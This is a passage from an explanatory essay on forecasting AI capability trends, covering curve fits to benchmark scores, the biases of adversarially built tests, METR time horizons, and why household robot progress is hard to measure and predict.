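The same two scores also fit a curve on which the share of wrong answers halves at regular intervals. Errors fell from 58.3% to 18.1%, a factor of 3.22. Since log₂ 3.22 = 1.69, they halved 1.69 times in 21 months, or once every 12.4 months. To fall from 18.1% to 1%, they would have to halve another log₂ 18.1 = 4.18 times, which would take 52 months at the same rate. A model would then reach 99% in the autumn of 2030, though the curve never reaches 100%.

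A third possibility is an S-curve, in which the odds of a correct answer (the share right divided by the share wrong) grow by a constant factor each month. The odds rose from 0.72 to 4.52 and, on this curve, would reach 99, or a score of 99%, after another 35 months.

| | Straight line | Errors halve | S-curve | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 58.9% | 64.7% | 61.2% | 62.4% |
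| November 2025 | 68.5% | 73.3% | 71.0% | 76.4% |
| September 2026 | 87.6% | 84.7% | 85.5% | 86.6% (unconfirmed) |
| Reaches 99% | March 2027 | October 2030 | May 2029 | |

The scores between the two end points don't settle whether the straight line, the halving curve or another curve is right. The straight line was almost eight points too low for November 2025, but it comes closest to the September 2026 score that Tabbit reported. With 213 questions, each score has a standard error of about three points. The record also rises in jumps that depend on when companies release models.

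The choice of curve hardly affects the forecast of when models will reach the human average, but it greatly affects the forecast of when their mistakes will become rare. All three curves pass the human average of 83.7% within two months of June 2026, while their dates for an error rate of 1% are up to three and a half years apart. Even 99% accuracy may be out of reach however good the models are, since three faulty answer keys among the 213 questions would be enough to prevent it.

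### Tests built from failures

Like HellaSwag, SimpleBench was meant to be hard for the models of its time, according to Epoch AI. Its first scores were therefore low partly because of how its makers chose the questions.

Choosing questions in this way also exaggerates later gains. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of a large pool of everyday questions, and researchers build a test from the other 5%. The model scores zero. If its successor gets half of those questions right and makes no new mistakes, the test score rises by 50 points, but success on the whole pool rises only from 95% to 97.5%. Someone who used both models at home would notice a much smaller improvement than the test score suggests. The percentage drop in mistakes is a fairer measure here, because it is 50% on both the test and the pool.

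*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) points out that this method can also remove every question that depends on a skill the model has already mastered, so the test no longer covers the whole ability. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that such filtering lowers the scores of models in general and tends to select questions on which people disagree. Those questions may keep scores down even after models have mastered the rest.

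But a test built to be hard can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats a score as an average over the difficulties of a test's questions. It proves that a test with no questions in some range of difficulty can completely miss an improvement confined to that range, however often researchers repeat the test. It also estimates how hard the questions are in 25 popular tests and finds that the difficulties are far from evenly spread in 10 of them.

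Their estimates use item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers also use. In its simplest form, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)).

Suppose every question in a test has the same difficulty, and the best model's ability starts five units below that difficulty and rises by two units every three months. The scores at three-month intervals will be 0.7%, 4.7%, 27%, 73%, 95% and 99%. Although ability rises steadily, models seem hardly able to do the task for the first three months, and six months later there seems to have been a breakthrough.

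Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in the spring of 2026 to at least 62.7% in September. ARC Prize noticed that leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. A modest improvement in working out the rules can therefore raise the score a great deal. The spring score was not evidence of a lasting limit, because a low score on a new test doesn't show how fast models are improving.

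The choice of tests can also bias the whole trend. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures AI capabilities, suspects that researchers tend to publish tests in fields where AI is about to improve. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that test tasks are nearly always easy to run and score, which makes it easier to train models on similar tasks. Few household jobs are easy to run as tests or to score.

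### Why robots have no combined measure

Combining many tests reduces dependence on any single one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates a single general ability for each language model from its scores on many tests. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests they take overlap enough. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, the method works because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

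Developers can still inflate such an index by training for well-known tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares estimates of model ability from nine tests that developers had optimised for with estimates from ten that they had not. The difference was about two months of progress. This suggests that training for particular tests explains only a small part of the rise since 2024, at least on the mostly written tests in the index.

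METR uses a more concrete measure, the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks and then estimate how a model's success rate *p* falls as the human time *t* increases. The usual formula is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

where α is higher for more capable models and β is how steeply success falls with length. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which *p* is one half. The left side is then zero, so log₂ *t* = α/β. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that the best horizons had passed ten hours by 2026, with a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and about every four months since 2023.

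METR fits an exponential curve to these horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why METR doesn't use an S-curve, which would level off. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that the trend doesn't have one.

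Doublings of the horizon may not all be equally difficult, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for models. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They add that the same relationship between task length and difficulty is not guaranteed to hold for tasks longer than 30 hours, the limit of METR's data.

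Robotics has no such measure, and Understanding Robots gives several reasons. The main developers of language models all optimise for coding and for agents that carry out long tasks, so their models' scores rise together, while robot companies often train a machine for one job, and success at that job doesn't reliably predict success even at closely related ones. Trials are also slow. The company Pantograph took a day and a half to put two language models through 160 trials on six robots. Most of the leading American companies don't release their best robot models, so hardly any outsiders can test them.

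Robotics researchers have started working on ways to measure progress. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends tournaments such as RoboArena because they need relatively few expensive trials. But a controller can win often while failing most of its tasks. *ManipulationNet* (2026) describes a plan for a shared set of handling tasks that would eventually provide a record of what robots could do at a given time. That record will need years of results before it can show a trend.

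The time a person needs for a physical task is probably a poor measure of how hard the task is for a machine, which would make it difficult to measure robots by time horizon. A person needs a second or two to turn a sock inside out and several minutes to walk across a large warehouse, yet the walk is easier for a robot. Researchers could check this with Nguyen and Fithian's analysis. If the time people need doesn't predict which tasks robots fail, a robot's time horizon means little.

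### Trends outside software

In 2025, METR examined whether the software trend holds in other domains. It estimated how long people need for the tasks in nine existing tests and calculated time horizons from published scores. For self-driving, it used data on Tesla's Full Self-Driving system and a different method.

| Field | Horizon in 2025 | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | About 50–200 minutes | Doubling every 2–6 months |
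| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Not comparable | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not measured |

METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. This is evidence against the view that the gains in software are a fluke. But the data were rough, many of the tests had no data on how long the tasks take humans, and AI already did well in most of the fields.

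Computer use and self-driving have lagged behind software in different ways. In computer use, models were far behind but improving about as fast as in software, so METR put the lag at about two years. Part of the difficulty may have been mechanical, since 75% of the failures examined in one of these tests were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks. Self-driving improved several times more slowly. Household robots will reach software's current level after a delay if they progress like computer use, but the gap will widen for years if they progress like self-driving.

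Video questions show why the same measure shouldn't be used for every ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this decline would put its 50% horizon at more than 1,000 minutes of video, yet much newer models still misjudge sizes and motives in short clips. Longer videos are only slightly harder because the questions don't require more steps.

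### What could sustain the gains, and what could slow them

A trend is better evidence when its cause is known and likely to continue. One cause of recent progress in robotics is shared pretraining, in which developers train one large model on varied data and then adapt it to each job. Rivière and Denain report that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now does this. They compare it to the point last decade when adapting a pretrained language model became better than training a new one for each task. If the comparison holds, improving the shared model will help with many jobs at once, unlike improvements made when engineers built a separate system for each job.

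Holson used to doubt that language models were much use to robots, because deciding the order of steps for making tea is easy and picking up the teapot is hard. He told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he changed his mind when companies began building robot models on top of models trained on text and images.

Language models also help by supervising robot models on tasks the robot models can't do alone, as Mythos Preview did. According to Anthropic, when language models could overrule a robot model, older ones ruined most of its performance, while the best recent ones preserve most of it. So progress in language models can improve robots without new robot data, and recordings are accumulating too.

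The main reason to expect slower progress is the amount of data needed to make a skill general. Holson estimates that each step toward generality takes about ten times as much data as the one before. If a company's data doubled every year, each step would take about 3.3 years (log₂ 10), and three steps would take about ten. If its data grew tenfold every year, three steps would take three years. His figure is only an estimate, and the robot that tidied new homes after training in about 104 others suggests that some steps need less data.

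Even measuring reliability takes a long time. If a robot has no failures in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 tries therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which would take four weeks at Pantograph's pace. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 tries would take more than nine months, and a new version of the software would need testing again. Companies with thousands of robots at work can collect this evidence much faster, but customers won't accept thousands of robots until they are fairly reliable.

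Software developers avoid much of the work of checking results because automated tests can do it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that agents lag on tasks without the conditions that make software suitable for them, such as clear specifications that a machine can check. Cleaning a kitchen is harder to check automatically because how clean it needs to be depends on who lives there, and a person usually has to look.

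### From road tests to paid rides

Waymo, the best-known case of slow progress from demonstration to product, took 15 years to get from its first drives on public roads to selling Holson a ride. If household robots took as long, counting from the videos of December 2025, dependable ones would go on general sale in about 2040. Holson's minimum is six years, so he doesn't treat Waymo's 15 as a rule.

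Self-driving cars and home robots both have to handle many rare events in places their makers don't control. Early demonstrations cover the common events, and most of the later work goes into the rare ones. If the distance between failures doubles every 20 months, as in METR's figure for Tesla, it would double nine times in 15 years, an improvement of about 500-fold. The two companies' systems differ, so this gives only a sense of scale. A home robot that succeeds half the time in a video may need an improvement of that size before its owner can leave it to do the dishes unsupervised.

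Home robots might take less time than Waymo did. Waymo started before neural networks transformed computer vision, and it had no pretrained models to build on. A car at speed can kill someone if it makes a mistake, but a slow robot arm can usually stop, and a broken plate costs little, so owners may accept a much higher failure rate. This applies less to humanoids. Holson points out that a humanoid falls over if it loses power, and that it moves its legs with dangerous force to keep its balance. He thinks a robot with arms on a wheeled base would be safe much sooner.

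Home robots could also take longer than cars did. Roads have lanes, signs and rules, and a car mainly has to avoid touching things. A household robot has to handle many kinds of objects, and kitchen layouts vary. Waymo is also only one case, and a successful one. Projects that never produced a product have no completion date, so an average based only on successful projects underestimates the usual delay.

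### One year ahead and ten

A recent trend is a fairly good guide to scores on the same kind of test a year ahead, because the causes of the gains rarely disappear that quickly and developers have often already started training the next model. The three SimpleBench curves give scores between 91% and 100% for June 2027, so all three put the best model above the present human average. The trend is a weaker guide to scores on a new test, where the first results depend on how hard the designers made it. The trend doesn't justify predicting a date for robots in homes, even one year ahead, because no combined measure exists to extend.

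Over ten years, small differences in the rate become enormous. The next table extends three of the doubling times that METR's data have produced.

| Doubling time | Increase after one year | Increase after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (software since 2023) | 8-fold | About a billion-fold |
| 7 months (software since 2019) | 3.3-fold | About 145,000-fold |
| 20 months (Tesla's self-driving) | 1.5-fold | 64-fold |

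The two rows for software describe the same field over different periods, yet their ten-year extrapolations differ by a factor of more than 7,000. Neither figure is realistic as a literal forecast. A billion-fold increase from a ten-hour horizon, for example, would mean tasks that take a person more than a million years. A forecast for 2036 therefore has to be based mainly on causes, such as whether companies can keep increasing their data and computing power, and whether more of either still removes the remaining mistakes.

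The kitchen robot that gets 95% of its jobs right would need to cut its error rate 87-fold to have an even chance of a month without a mistake. That is log₂ 87 = 6.4 halvings. The recent software trend would suggest four months per halving, if horizons grow in proportion to the time between errors. At that rate, the robot would be ready in a little over two years. At the pace of Tesla's cars, it would need almost 11 years. To choose between those estimates, someone would have to give successive robots the same jobs in unfamiliar homes for several years and count how often each one failed.
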